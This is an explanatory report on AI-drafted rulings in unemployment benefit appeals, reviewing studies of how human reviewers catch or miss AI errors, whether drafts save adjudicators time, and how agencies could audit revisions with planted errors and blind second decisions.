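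The caseworkers could not tell how accurate the chatbot was. Their estimates had a correlation of just 0.04 with its actual accuracy, where 1 would be perfect. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly when the chatbot was always right. A reviewer can therefore accept too many wrong drafts and also reject too many right ones. If an agency only urged referees to be more skeptical, they could reject even more correct drafts.

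Referees have some advantages over these caseworkers, who help clients with a dozen or more programs and do not decide claims. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas a referee can consult the statute and replay the hearing. Knowledge alone may not protect a referee from wrong suggestions, though, since they did the most damage on the questions caseworkers knew best.

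### Recommendations with the evidence attached

Law students reviewing court files did much better with AI help. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which a creditor can win because the defendant never responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages that support its answer.

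The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The correct answers came from trained research assistants, three of whom had reviewed every case independently. Students with the assistant were faster and, on the average requirement, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students had judged correctly.

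The gains varied by type of defect. In 18 of the reviews, the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Unassisted students caught 61 percent of these defects and assisted students caught 94 percent. In six reviews, the creditor had not properly shown how it came to own the debt, and each group caught only half of these defects. These samples are too small to establish how well students would catch each kind of defect in a larger set of cases.

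The students could check the assistant's answers in a way the caseworkers could not. If it gave a date for the last payment, a student could check the quoted page. The assistant was also more accurate than unassisted students on all seven requirements, so following it usually helped. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while evidence they could verify reduced this reliance. A full draft ruling contains a long free-form explanation. Quotations could help a referee check the dates of the missed shifts, but they could not settle whether the worker was telling the truth about her calls.

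How much a draft helps may also depend on the reviewer's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' accuracy. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains. A new referee might likewise learn more than a veteran from a good draft but be less able to recognize a bad one.

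In the largest trial, conducted in working courts, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an AI legal assistant built for Pakistan's courts, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, an estimated 6.3 percent more at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and a measure of writing quality rose slightly.

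This is good evidence that AI help need not make courts worse, but it does not show how judges respond to a wrong draft. The judges chose what to ask JudgeGPT, and the specific training shifted their requests away from generating full texts and towards improving or summarizing text. Appeal rates are also only a rough measure of accuracy, because a losing party may not recognize an error or be able to afford an appeal.

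### Doctors' drafts and opinionated writing tools

Doctors who answer patients' messages with AI drafts edit text much as a referee does. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address each error, and they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates. Yet 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

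All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many errors they would have made on their own. A reply to a patient is also shorter and less formal than a ruling, and a physician does not hold a hearing just before writing it. The share of errors the physicians caught is therefore a poor estimate for referees. The finding that professionals judged the drafts safe while missing most of the errors in them applies better to referees. In everyday use, clinicians may ignore drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4 percent of the drafts.

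In *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent when the suggestion was correct to about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82 to 46 percent. Experience is likely to protect referees too, but only partly. The comparison with referees is limited because the radiologists saw a suggested category, with no written reasons to examine, and received wrong suggestions far more often than Nevada's 90 percent standard would allow.

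Experiments on opinion writing suggest that rejecting a model's text does not always remove its influence. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026), 2,582 people wrote about public issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Some used an assistant that suggested text favoring one side. Participants' attitudes moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept its text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

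A referee who deletes the sentence "the claimant gave no notice" from a draft could likewise still doubt the worker more than before reading it. But the effect on findings of fact could be much smaller, because a referee has testimony and a legal duty to weigh it, while a hearing record can't settle an opinion about the death penalty.

### Designs that might weaken the pull

Agencies can change what the referee sees and when. Each of these designs gives up some of the convenience of a finished ruling.

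| Design | Use in the absence case | Extra work for the referee |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative decision first | The referee records a view on the phone calls before opening the draft | Weighing the evidence without a draft |
| Draft without an outcome | The draft gives the undisputed facts, both accounts of the calls and the law | Writing the disputed findings and the conclusion |
| Drafts for both sides | One draft awards benefits and the other denies them | Reading and comparing two rulings |
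| List of contrary evidence | The draft denies benefits but lists the testimony about Denise | Checking each item against the record |

Asking people for a tentative decision before they see the AI's advice has had mixed results as a remedy. In another experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people judged three criminal cases, with wrong AI advice in the last one. Of those who judged that case before seeing the advice, 66 percent were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged it afterward. But when the first group then saw the wrong advice and had to confirm or modify it, 43 percent gave the right answer. At the same step, 34 percent of the other group were right, and the difference was not statistically significant. The larger experiment had a similar result, with about 30 percent of each group answering correctly in all three cases with wrong advice.

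Few people in the smaller experiment adopted the wrong advice outright, but nearly half chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as incorrect. In a misconduct appeal, if a draft that wrongly denied benefits left the referee similarly unsure, the burden of proof would protect the worker, but it would not protect an employer from a draft that wrongly awarded benefits.

Agudo and colleagues also describe two more encouraging studies. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw it first. Green and Chen found that people predicted defendants' pretrial behavior most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's. The benefit may therefore depend on the task. An agency could also require a final decision, rather than a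 tentative one, before any drafting begins. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported that Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he decides the case.

A draft without an outcome would remove the most obvious anchor. Social Security applied the same idea when it hid its model's estimates of success from adjudicators. In the nearest test among lawyers, Worledge and colleagues compared ways of helping 206 law students read legal complaints. They report that AI highlighting cut the time needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This favors pointing referees to the evidence over summarizing it for them, though the experiment did not measure anchoring. A draft without an outcome could still bias the decision if it described the employer's account in detail and the worker's in one line.

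In their other study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them discuss each question with GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often drafts are wrong. If 10 percent are wrong, a design that raises accuracy on those drafts by nine percentage points but lowers it on the rest by one point leaves the total number of errors unchanged. An agency might still accept the trade if the design prevented wrongful denials and the errors it added were wrongful awards, or if the agency valued the referee's independent judgment. Reading two rulings would also take time that the agency hoped to save.

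Showing contrary evidence has had better results. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested a program that selected which AI-written analyses to show people who were predicting incomes or repeat offending. Some analyses supported the AI's recommendation and others opposed it. With the program's selections, people made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately. In the absence case, though, a list of contrary evidence would help only if it included Denise. A model that left her out of the draft might also leave her out of the list, so the agency could make the list from a separate search of the transcript.

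Warnings would cost much less, but they work unreliably. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning participants about the writing assistant's bias, before or after they used it, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. In a Boston University experiment described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a warning made students more likely to verify ChatGPT's summaries of academic sources but did not significantly affect how often they checked its mathematics. Some students said they checked less because of the time limit.

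Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI should check a human's decision, much as Insight does at Social Security. Their participants abandoned correct answers even when they had decided first, so the researchers also want another person to resolve disagreements. In the absence case, the referee would rule for the worker, the model might flag the ruling, and a second referee would listen to the testimony about Denise before anyone changed it. The agency would have to pay for the second referee, and the first would still have to write the ruling.

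## Whether checking drafts saves adjudicators time

Most safeguards against a wrong draft, such as replaying testimony or bringing in a second referee, use some of the staff time the agency bought the tool to save. The saving therefore depends on how carefully referees check the drafts and how long the rulings would have taken without them.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a referee takes r minutes to review a draft, has to rewrite a share p of the drafts, and takes w minutes for each rewrite. The average staff time per ruling is then:

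staff time = r + p × w

The tool saves time if this is less than d, the time the referee would take to write the ruling without it. The few minutes the model takes to draft do not count, because the referee can do other work meanwhile.

In Nevada, writing a ruling unaided takes from 10 minutes to several hours, and reviewing an AI draft takes 10 to 30 minutes, according to a March 2026 report in The Nevada Independent. The tool saves no time on a ruling that takes 10 minutes to write, because even the shortest review takes as long.

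Estimating the time saved on a longer ruling requires some assumptions. Suppose the ruling takes 180 minutes to write or rewrite, and the referee has to rewrite one draft in ten. The first figure matches the three-hour average that Stanfield gave in 2024, and the second comes from the contract's 90 percent standard, but neither is a measured value for the finished tool. With a 30-minute review, the average is 48 minutes per ruling, and the tool saves 132. A proper check might mean rereading the record. Assuming review then takes 90 minutes, the tool saves 72 minutes.

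| Ruling | Unaided (d) | Review (r) | Average rewriting (p × w) | Total with a draft | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 min | 10 min | 1 min | 11 min | −1 min |
| Long, quick check | 180 min* | 30 min | 18 min* | 48 min | 132 min |
| Long, record reread | 180 min* | 90 min* | 18 min* | 108 min | 72 min |

*Assumed, or calculated from assumed values. The short ruling also assumes that one draft in ten needs rewriting.

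Morgan Shah's objection that only cursory review saves time therefore holds for short rulings but may not hold for long ones. But 90 minutes might not be enough for the longest cases. Stanfield told Route Fifty that a hearing can last five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, the transcript would run to about 45,000 words and take roughly three hours to read. He expected referees to check a draft in three to five minutes.

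A low rewriting rate can also mean that referees are missing errors, because they rewrite only the drafts they recognize as faulty. If they miss half of the faulty drafts in the quick-check example, p falls to 0.05 and the average time falls from 48 to 39 minutes, so the tool looks faster because more errors get through.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar calculation in *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a human expert. But after counting the time to review that work and redo the 61 percent of tasks on which it fell short, the researchers found that an expert using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. An expert using the weaker GPT-4o was slower than one working alone. Current models are much better and should need fewer rewrites, but as rewriting declines,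 review makes up a larger share of the remaining time.

### Why reported savings can mislead

The simplest mistake in estimating time saved is to count drafting but not checking. In 2024, Stanfield compared three hours of human work with five minutes for the AI. His later estimate of five minutes did include a check, but it would make a three-hour ruling 36 times faster, whereas the state's "four times faster" would mean 45 minutes. Timothy Galluzi, the state's chief information officer, told StateScoop that AI prescreening had made the approval of unemployment claims 30 times faster, though he may have meant a different tool. At that rate, a three-hour appeals ruling would take six minutes, less than the department's own minimum for review.

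Staff can also misjudge how much time they save. In an early 2025 experiment, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly chose which tasks experienced software developers could do with AI. The developers took 19 percent longer on those tasks (METR 2026) but believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster (Moon 2026). METR thinks that by early 2026 developers were probably faster with AI, although its follow-up could not measure the gain reliably. When METR (2026) later surveyed people about the value AI added to their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew about the earlier misjudgment.

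A pilot can overstate the time saved if the agency chooses easy cases. Suppose a simple ruling takes an hour to write and 10 minutes to check, and one draft in 20 has to be rewritten from scratch. The tool cuts the average time to 13 minutes, a saving of 78 percent. A complex ruling might take four hours to write and 90 minutes to check, with three drafts in ten needing a rewrite. The average time would then be 162 minutes, a saving of about a third. An agency that applied the pilot's 78 percent to complex rulings would expect to save more than three hours on each, but would actually save an average of 78 minutes.

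Errors can also create work later, when a higher body sends a case back. Suppose each returned case takes six hours of staff time. In the quick-check example, the tool would have to cause about 37 extra returns per 100 rulings to cancel its saving. For a 20-minute ruling with a 10-minute review, about two extra returns per 100 would be enough. Staff time understates the harm from errors, because a wrong denial that the claimant never appeals creates no further work for the agency.

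### Government trials of office assistants

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs most of the country's benefits system. It gave 3,549 corporate staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The trial excluded frontline offices such as Jobcentres. From surveys of users and non-users, DWP (2026) estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day on routine tasks. Thirty percent of users thought they saved more than an hour.

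The 19-minute estimate is weak evidence. Staff reported all the times themselves, and the department did not assign licenses at random. Without an adjustment for interest in AI, the estimate falls to between 10 and 12 minutes. The separate estimates for eight tasks average about 19 minutes but add up to 155, so the 19-minute figure may be an average per task. The total, more than two and a half hours saved a day, is hard to believe. In interviews, some users said checking Copilot's work had cancelled out the time it saved.

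The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) corrected users' estimates of time saved by subtracting time spent on outputs they discarded and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving from 1.7 hours to 0.4 for editing a written document, but only from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting one.

The department also watched six people do tasks with Copilot and five without it. Those with Copilot summarized reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. But they took longer to analyze data and did it less accurately, although users had reported large time savings on such work in their diaries. With so few people, differences in skill could explain these results.

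| Work | Perceived effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, METR's early 2025 experiment | 20% faster | 19% slower |
| Colorado's follow-up questions | Half of the adjudicators thought they saved time | 4 seconds saved, which could be chance |
| Data analysis, UK business department | 2 hours saved per task | 4.5 minutes slower |
| Emails, UK business department | About 12 minutes saved per email | 13 seconds faster |
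| Summaries, UK business department | 1.6 hours saved per task | 29 minutes faster |

The business department's perceived figures are its users' uncorrected estimates. They come from everyday work, while the measured figures come from set tasks, so the gaps between the two are only approximate. The Home Office's saving on asylum transcripts was also self-reported, and there is no measured figure to compare it with.

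### Drafted replies to patients

Trials of AI-drafted replies to patients concern a task closer to the referee's. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing such drafts may take longer than writing a reply. But the researchers compared AI drafts with real replies and have not yet measured how long doctors spend editing (Patient Care Online, 2026).

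*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a hospital study that did record times, shows how extra reading can offset time saved in writing. Clinicians who started with a blank reply typically spent 34 seconds reading before they acted and 88 seconds writing. Those who kept at least a tenth of the AI draft spent 53 seconds reading and 74 writing. Total time was 157 seconds with a blank reply and 153 with the draft, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians chose whether to use each draft, so the two sets of messages may have differed in difficulty.

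Reading drafts that go unused also takes time. At the New York health system where professionals left most drafts unused, a reply took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But TechTarget reported that the researchers estimated that when professionals read a draft and did not use it, they spent about 135 percent more time on the message. A referee who reads a full draft ruling and then writes a new one would lose time in the same way.

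Earlier trials found no time savings either. One covered 10,679 replies and compared physicians who had AI drafts with others who got them later or not at all. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that physicians with drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. Physician's Weekly reported that Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading, writing or reply times among 162 clinicians, although users thought the drafts were good for their well-being.

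These trials mostly used older models, and a reply that takes two or three minutes leaves little time to save. They are better evidence about Nevada's 10-minute rulings than about those that take several hours.

### Experiments in legal work

Experiments with law students have found clearer time savings, but the students who reviewed debt cases for Worledge and colleagues answered set questions and did not write rulings.

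Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six drafting and research tasks, including a legal memo and a motion. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that students were 14 to 37 percent faster with a tool that retrieved legal sources and 12 to 28 percent faster with an OpenAI reasoning model. Quality improved on most tasks. On a 180-minute ruling, savings of 12 to 37 percent would be about 22 to 67 minutes, less than in either long-ruling example. Newer models might save more time, but adjudicators might save less than the students, who had no hearing record to check.

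A model's success on separate tasks may not carry over to a whole case. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) concludes from published tests that models do well on individual legal tasks but are not yet reliable on demanding, multi-step work. In a misconduct ruling, a mistake about who phoned whom can make the reasoning that follows useless, so the referee may have to rewrite most of the draft.

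### The agency's case for speed

The Nevada department responds to doubts about time savings by saying that reviewing a ruling takes less time than writing one, especially for a referee who was at the hearing. This is plausible if the draft arrives while the referee still remembers the testimony. A referee who opens it three weeks and dozens of hearings later may have to go back to the recording.

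The department also argues that delay harms claimants. Gizmodo reported that during the pandemic, the longer appeals took, the more likely workers were to fall behind on home and car payments. This is a strong reason to value even a modest time saving. If each appeal needs a one-hour hearing and a three-hour ruling, a referee using the 90-minute check and doing some rewriting could finish about 1.4 times as many appeals in the same hours. With the 30-minute check, the referee could finish about 2.2 times as many.

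Claimants would also benefit from the careful version if the department plans workloads around it and uses the time saved to hear more appeals. Faster writing will help them less if most of the wait comes from scheduling witnesses or interpreters.

### What a sound trial would record

A fair trial would randomly assign incoming appeals, both simple and complex, to a group with drafts and a group without. If adjudicators found a draft useless and started again, that time would still count toward the draft group's total. The agency should choose the cases, because in METR's follow-up between 30 and 50 percent of developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they could not use AI, so the trial should follow every assigned appeal to the end.

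The agency's software could log the time referees spend on the transcript, the recording, legal research and editing, so the result would not depend on their estimates. The total should include time spent by other staff, such as anyone who corrects transcripts or investigates disagreements with the tool. According to U.S. Medicine, Sterling Thomas of the GAO told lawmakers that pilots must show that a tool makes the adjudicator's job easier, because correcting an AI's mistakes can make it harder.

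Experts who do not know which rulings began as AI drafts should grade both groups, and the agency should track later appeals and returned cases. It should also report results separately for short and long rulings, since an average could hide a loss on the short ones. The trial needs to run for months because review times may fall as referees get used to the drafts. Referees could be faster because they have learned where the tool makes mistakes or because they have stopped looking for them, and the agency cannot tell which from the time logs alone.

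## How to measure whether adjudicators revise drafts

Software can log how long each draft stays open and how much of its text changes, but an agency can learn little from these figures about whether the referee corrected what was wrong. It can get better evidence by testing referees on drafts that contain known errors and by having other people decide some of the same appeals without a draft.

As of December 2026, no benefit agency appears to have published figures on whether adjudicators revise AI-drafted rulings. The closest data come from Colorado, where Magesh and colleagues logged how adjudicators edited AI-drafted questions. Most other studies of editing come from medicine, where clinicians revise AI-drafted notes and messages before signing or sending them.

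### Time open and text changed

At 250 words a minute, a 1,500-word ruling takes six minutes to read, so a referee who signs it after 40 seconds has not read it all. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have left the draft open over lunch. To exclude such interruptions, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* left out messages that clinicians took more than ten minutes to start answering. That cutoff would not suit appeals, because a referee may pause that long to replay testimony.

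A log of what the referee opened would be more useful. If she signed a finding about the phone calls without opening the recording or the phone log, she relied on her memory or on the draft.

Asking adjudicators how carefully they check drafts is a poor way to measure whether they revise them. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported verifying about 70 percent of AI-drafted content on average, but the survey could not distinguish clinicians who skimmed only the safe passages from those who had become complacent.

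Edit distance counts the changes between the draft and the signed text. The common version, Levenshtein distance, is the fewest characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives the share edited.

Suppose an AI draft in the absence case awards benefits because "The claimant did call her supervisor." The table compares two possible edits to that sentence.

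| Referee's version | Characters changed | Share edited | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant did not call her supervisor. | 4 | 10% | Reversed |
| The claimant telephoned her supervisor. | 10 | 26% | None |

If revision is measured by the share of text changed, adding "not" to a ruling of 6,000 characters would score less than 0.1 percent, even though it could turn an award into a denial. A referee who rewrote a whole page in her own style could score above 50 percent without changing anything that matters to the parties.

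Researchers still often use edit distance because it is easy to compute. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and lists edit distance and message length as common measures. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that researchers often gave no reason for their choice of measures.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard editing rates are to interpret. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 15 percent of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. The physicians also rated 356 drafts, and 5.3 percent of these contained an error that could have caused serious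 harm if nobody corrected it. The editing rates don't show whether physicians corrected those errors, because a physician could fix a dangerous error by changing a few words, or rewrite most of a note and still miss it.

The measured share of a draft that is retained also depends on the formula. In the Dutch hospital study of patient messages, clinicians started from the AI draft in 58 percent of replies but kept a substantial part of it in only about a quarter of all replies. Where they discarded most of the draft, the median word overlap was 58 percent by one measure and 1 percent by another. An agency that reports "text retained" therefore needs to publish its formula.

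### Similarity of meaning

Software can also estimate how far an edit changed the meaning. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. The software then scores how closely the two lists match, usually with 1 as the closest match. This method handles synonyms such as "telephoned" and "called" better than edit distance does. But two full rulings that differ only by a "not" would probably still score close to 1, because they share nearly all their content.

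In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) measured both how much text reviewers edited and how much the edits changed its meaning. Ten resident physicians edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one summary written by AI and one by physicians, and the residents did not know which was which. They had three minutes for each summary. On average, they edited 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the physicians' text, changing the meaning by 2.4 percent and 4.9 percent, respectively.

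The residents may have edited the AI summaries less partly because they overlooked errors. Senior physicians judged the edited physician versions freer of false statements in 26 percent of comparisons and the edited AI versions freer in 9.5 percent, though most of the differences were slight. Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI summaries were better to begin with, and the senior physicians did find the edited AI versions more complete.

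### Counting substantive revisions

A substantive revision changes the outcome, a finding of fact or the reasoning. To count these revisions, a person or a language model has to read and classify each edit.

The first problem is deciding what counts as one edit. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines an "atomic edit" as the smallest change that reflects a single intention. If a referee decides to believe the worker and therefore rewrites the finding about the calls, the paragraph on credibility and the outcome, she has made one substantive revision in three places.

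Jeong and colleagues also ask whether the material given to the model supports each edit. In 30,000 patient encounters, they estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one unsupported addition. Such additions are often harmless in medicine, since a doctor may add something she observed, but in a ruling they need investigation because the findings must rest on the record. The referee may have remembered testimony that the transcript left out, or she may have relied on something neither party had a chance to answer.

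People who classify edits to drafts will not always agree. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people classified 713 edits from 200 notes. After training, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most edits concerned clinical facts, such as tests and symptoms, and far fewer concerned terminology or style. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it does not measure how often they accepted a draft unchanged.

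Guo and colleagues count a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as a style edit, while Jeong and colleagues treat a change in confidence as clinical content. An agency should treat changes in confidence as substantive. If the referee finds that the worker probably did not call, the employer has proved that point, but a finding that she may not have called is not enough to prove it.

Even a careful count of substantive revisions leaves out errors the adjudicator missed and includes revisions that made a correct draft worse.

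### Two offices with the same agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of drafts whose outcome the referee leaves unchanged. A high rate can result from accurate drafts or from referees who sign whatever they get, so it is not proof of either. The catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that referees correct, can differ greatly between two offices with the same agreement rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
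|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with the wrong outcome | 100 | 30 |
| Outcomes changed by referees | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 25 | 30 |
| Correct drafts made wrong | 5 | 0 |
| **Agreement rate** | **97%** | **97%** |
| **Catch rate** | **25%** | **100%** |
| **Wrong rulings signed** | **80** | **0** |

Office A's referees miss 75 wrong drafts and spoil five correct ones, so they sign 80 wrong rulings. Office B's referees sign none.

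Nevada's planned investigations would not reveal this difference, because they begin only when a referee disagrees with the tool. In Office A, they would cover the 30 changed outcomes and find the referees right in 25, which would seem reassuring.

A target for the agreement rate would not help either. If managers told Office B to lower its rate to 90 percent, its referees would have to change 100 outcomes, at least 70 of which were correct. A rising rate is also ambiguous, because drafts can improve. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the use of drafts rose from 12 to 20 percent after staff refined the instructions to the model.

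### Planted errors

The catch rate, the rate at which reviewers catch incorrect drafts, is harder to measure because the agency has to know which drafts are wrong. *From Process to Evidence*, which discusses AI-assisted legal drafting, treats this rate as the most critical figure.

An agency can measure this by planting errors in correct drafts and checking whether the signed rulings fix them. In the absence case, it might reverse the finding about the calls in one version and delete the testimony about Denise in another. It should keep the results for the two kinds of error separate, since omissions are harder to notice. The errors should be realistic, like the wrong citations and overlooked documents that Nevada's testers found.

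*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts with errors planted in AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. Disagreeing with a rating is easier than rewriting a finding, so these rates can't predict how referees would perform, but they show why an agency needs to measure both. Suppose referees with the same rates reviewed Office A's 1,000 drafts and changed every outcome they objected to. They would correct 44 of the 100 wrong drafts but wrongly change 90 of the 900 correct ones. They would then sign 146 wrong rulings, compared with 100 if they had accepted every draft.

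The frequency of planted errors can also affect the result. If a referee meets errors as often as the radiologists did in the mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion*, she might become more suspicious than she is in ordinary work.

### A decision made without the draft

The strongest evidence comes from having a second referee decide the same case without seeing the draft. The second referee listens to the recording, reads the documents, and records findings and an outcome. The agency compares these with both the draft and the signed ruling. This can reveal an omission that nobody planted, because the second referee works from the record and may find evidence the draft left out.

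A disagreement does not prove that the signed ruling is wrong. In *Bundley*, which involved no AI draft, the referee and the Board of Review believed different witnesses. The signing referee also took part in the hearing and may have had good reasons that the recording does not convey. The agency therefore needs to know how often two referees disagree when neither has a draft. It should also send disputed cases to a third person who does not know which ruling began with an AI draft.

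A randomized comparison avoids this last problem. The tool could draft a ruling for every appeal, while the agency hid a random half of the drafts from the referees, who would write those rulings themselves. Suppose the signed outcome matched the draft's in 97 percent of cases when the referee saw the draft and 85 percent when she did not. Seeing the drafts would then have changed about 12 in every 100 rulings to match the draft. Some of these changes could correct mistakes the referees would otherwise have made, so blind graders would have to judge whether the drafts made the rulings better or worse.

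*From Process to Evidence* raises a general objection to statistical testing. Lawyers can validate a search of a fixed set of documents by measuring how many of the relevant ones it finds, but a generated document is a single piece of writing, and a judgment about one does not carry over to the next. This is a good reason not to treat an audit as proof that any particular ruling is sound. The objection is weaker against estimating how often an office signs wrong rulings, because the office's signed rulings are also a fixed set that an agency can sample.

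### Objections to measuring referees

Planting errors in live appeals could deprive someone of benefits. The agency could intercept the ruling before mailing it, but the error might already have influenced the referee's view of the case, so the appeal would need a new decision-maker. Planting them in closed appeals is safer, but referees would probably realize they were being tested and might take more care, as Colorado's adjudicators may have done in their trial. The catch rate may therefore be higher than in ordinary work.

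Referees might also object that detailed logs threaten their independence. A manager who can see every deleted sentence could pressure referees who often award benefits or who disagree with the tool. Glaze and colleagues note that France has made judicial analytics a crime.

Social Security's experience offers some support for both sides. Its appeals staff used data in focused reviews of how individual judges handled evidence and policy. They found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result, and responded with training materials. Skimming a draft that is usually right is a similar shortcut, so this kind of review could help. But data on how people work can also easily be used to make them work faster. The same office set numeric productivity standards for its professional staff, whose output rose from 94 cases per person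 in fiscal year 2009 to 161 in 2017.

An agency could reduce the threat by giving individual results only to the referee and a separate quality team, and by barring their use in pay or discipline. Managers would see only figures for the whole office. These limits would make it harder to deal with a referee who never reads the drafts, though the quality team could still look more closely when review times are very short.

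Referees who know that the agency counts edits can also make edits just to look diligent. Edit distance is the easiest measure to inflate, because a referee can raise it by replacing "called" with "telephoned" throughout a ruling. Counting only edits coded as substantive excludes most of these edits. A referee could still raise her catch rate by changing many outcomes, so the agency also has to count the correct drafts she makes wrong.

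### A workable audit

A mid-sized state could audit its decisions each quarter. Oregon issued 1,183 first-level decisions in November 2025, a rate of roughly 3,500 a quarter. If a state that size used AI drafts for all its decisions, it could select 200 at random after the referees had signed them, including those that nobody had edited or appealed.

For every appeal, the software would keep the original draft, the retrieved passages, the signed ruling, and a log of when the referee opened the draft and the evidence. For the 200 selected appeals, a referee from another office would decide the case from the recording and documents without seeing the draft or the ruling. A third referee would resolve disagreements, and coders would classify the edits.

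If each blind decision took two hours, the 200 would take 400 hours, a little less than one full-time referee's work for the quarter. Resolving disagreements and coding edits would take more time. A tool that saved 72 minutes per ruling, as in the earlier example of a careful check, would save 4,200 hours that quarter, so the blind decisions would use about a tenth of the time saved. If the tool saved only 15 minutes per ruling, they would use nearly half of it.

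Results from a single quarter would be imprecise. If a tenth of the drafts were wrong, the sample would contain about 20 wrong drafts. If referees corrected 15 of them, the measured catch rate would be 75 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 53 to 89 percent. After a year, with about 80 wrong drafts, the range would narrow to about 65 to 83 percent. Figures for individual referees would be far less certain, which is another reason to keep them out of performance reviews.

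According to Magesh and colleagues, federal and state quality teams already review a random sample of first-level unemployment determinations each quarter. An agency could use a similar process for appeals, but have reviewers make a blind decision before they see the signed ruling.

The audit would also need a procedure for correcting errors found after the appeal deadline. Otherwise, it could show that a worker had wrongly lost her benefits and still leave the denial in place.

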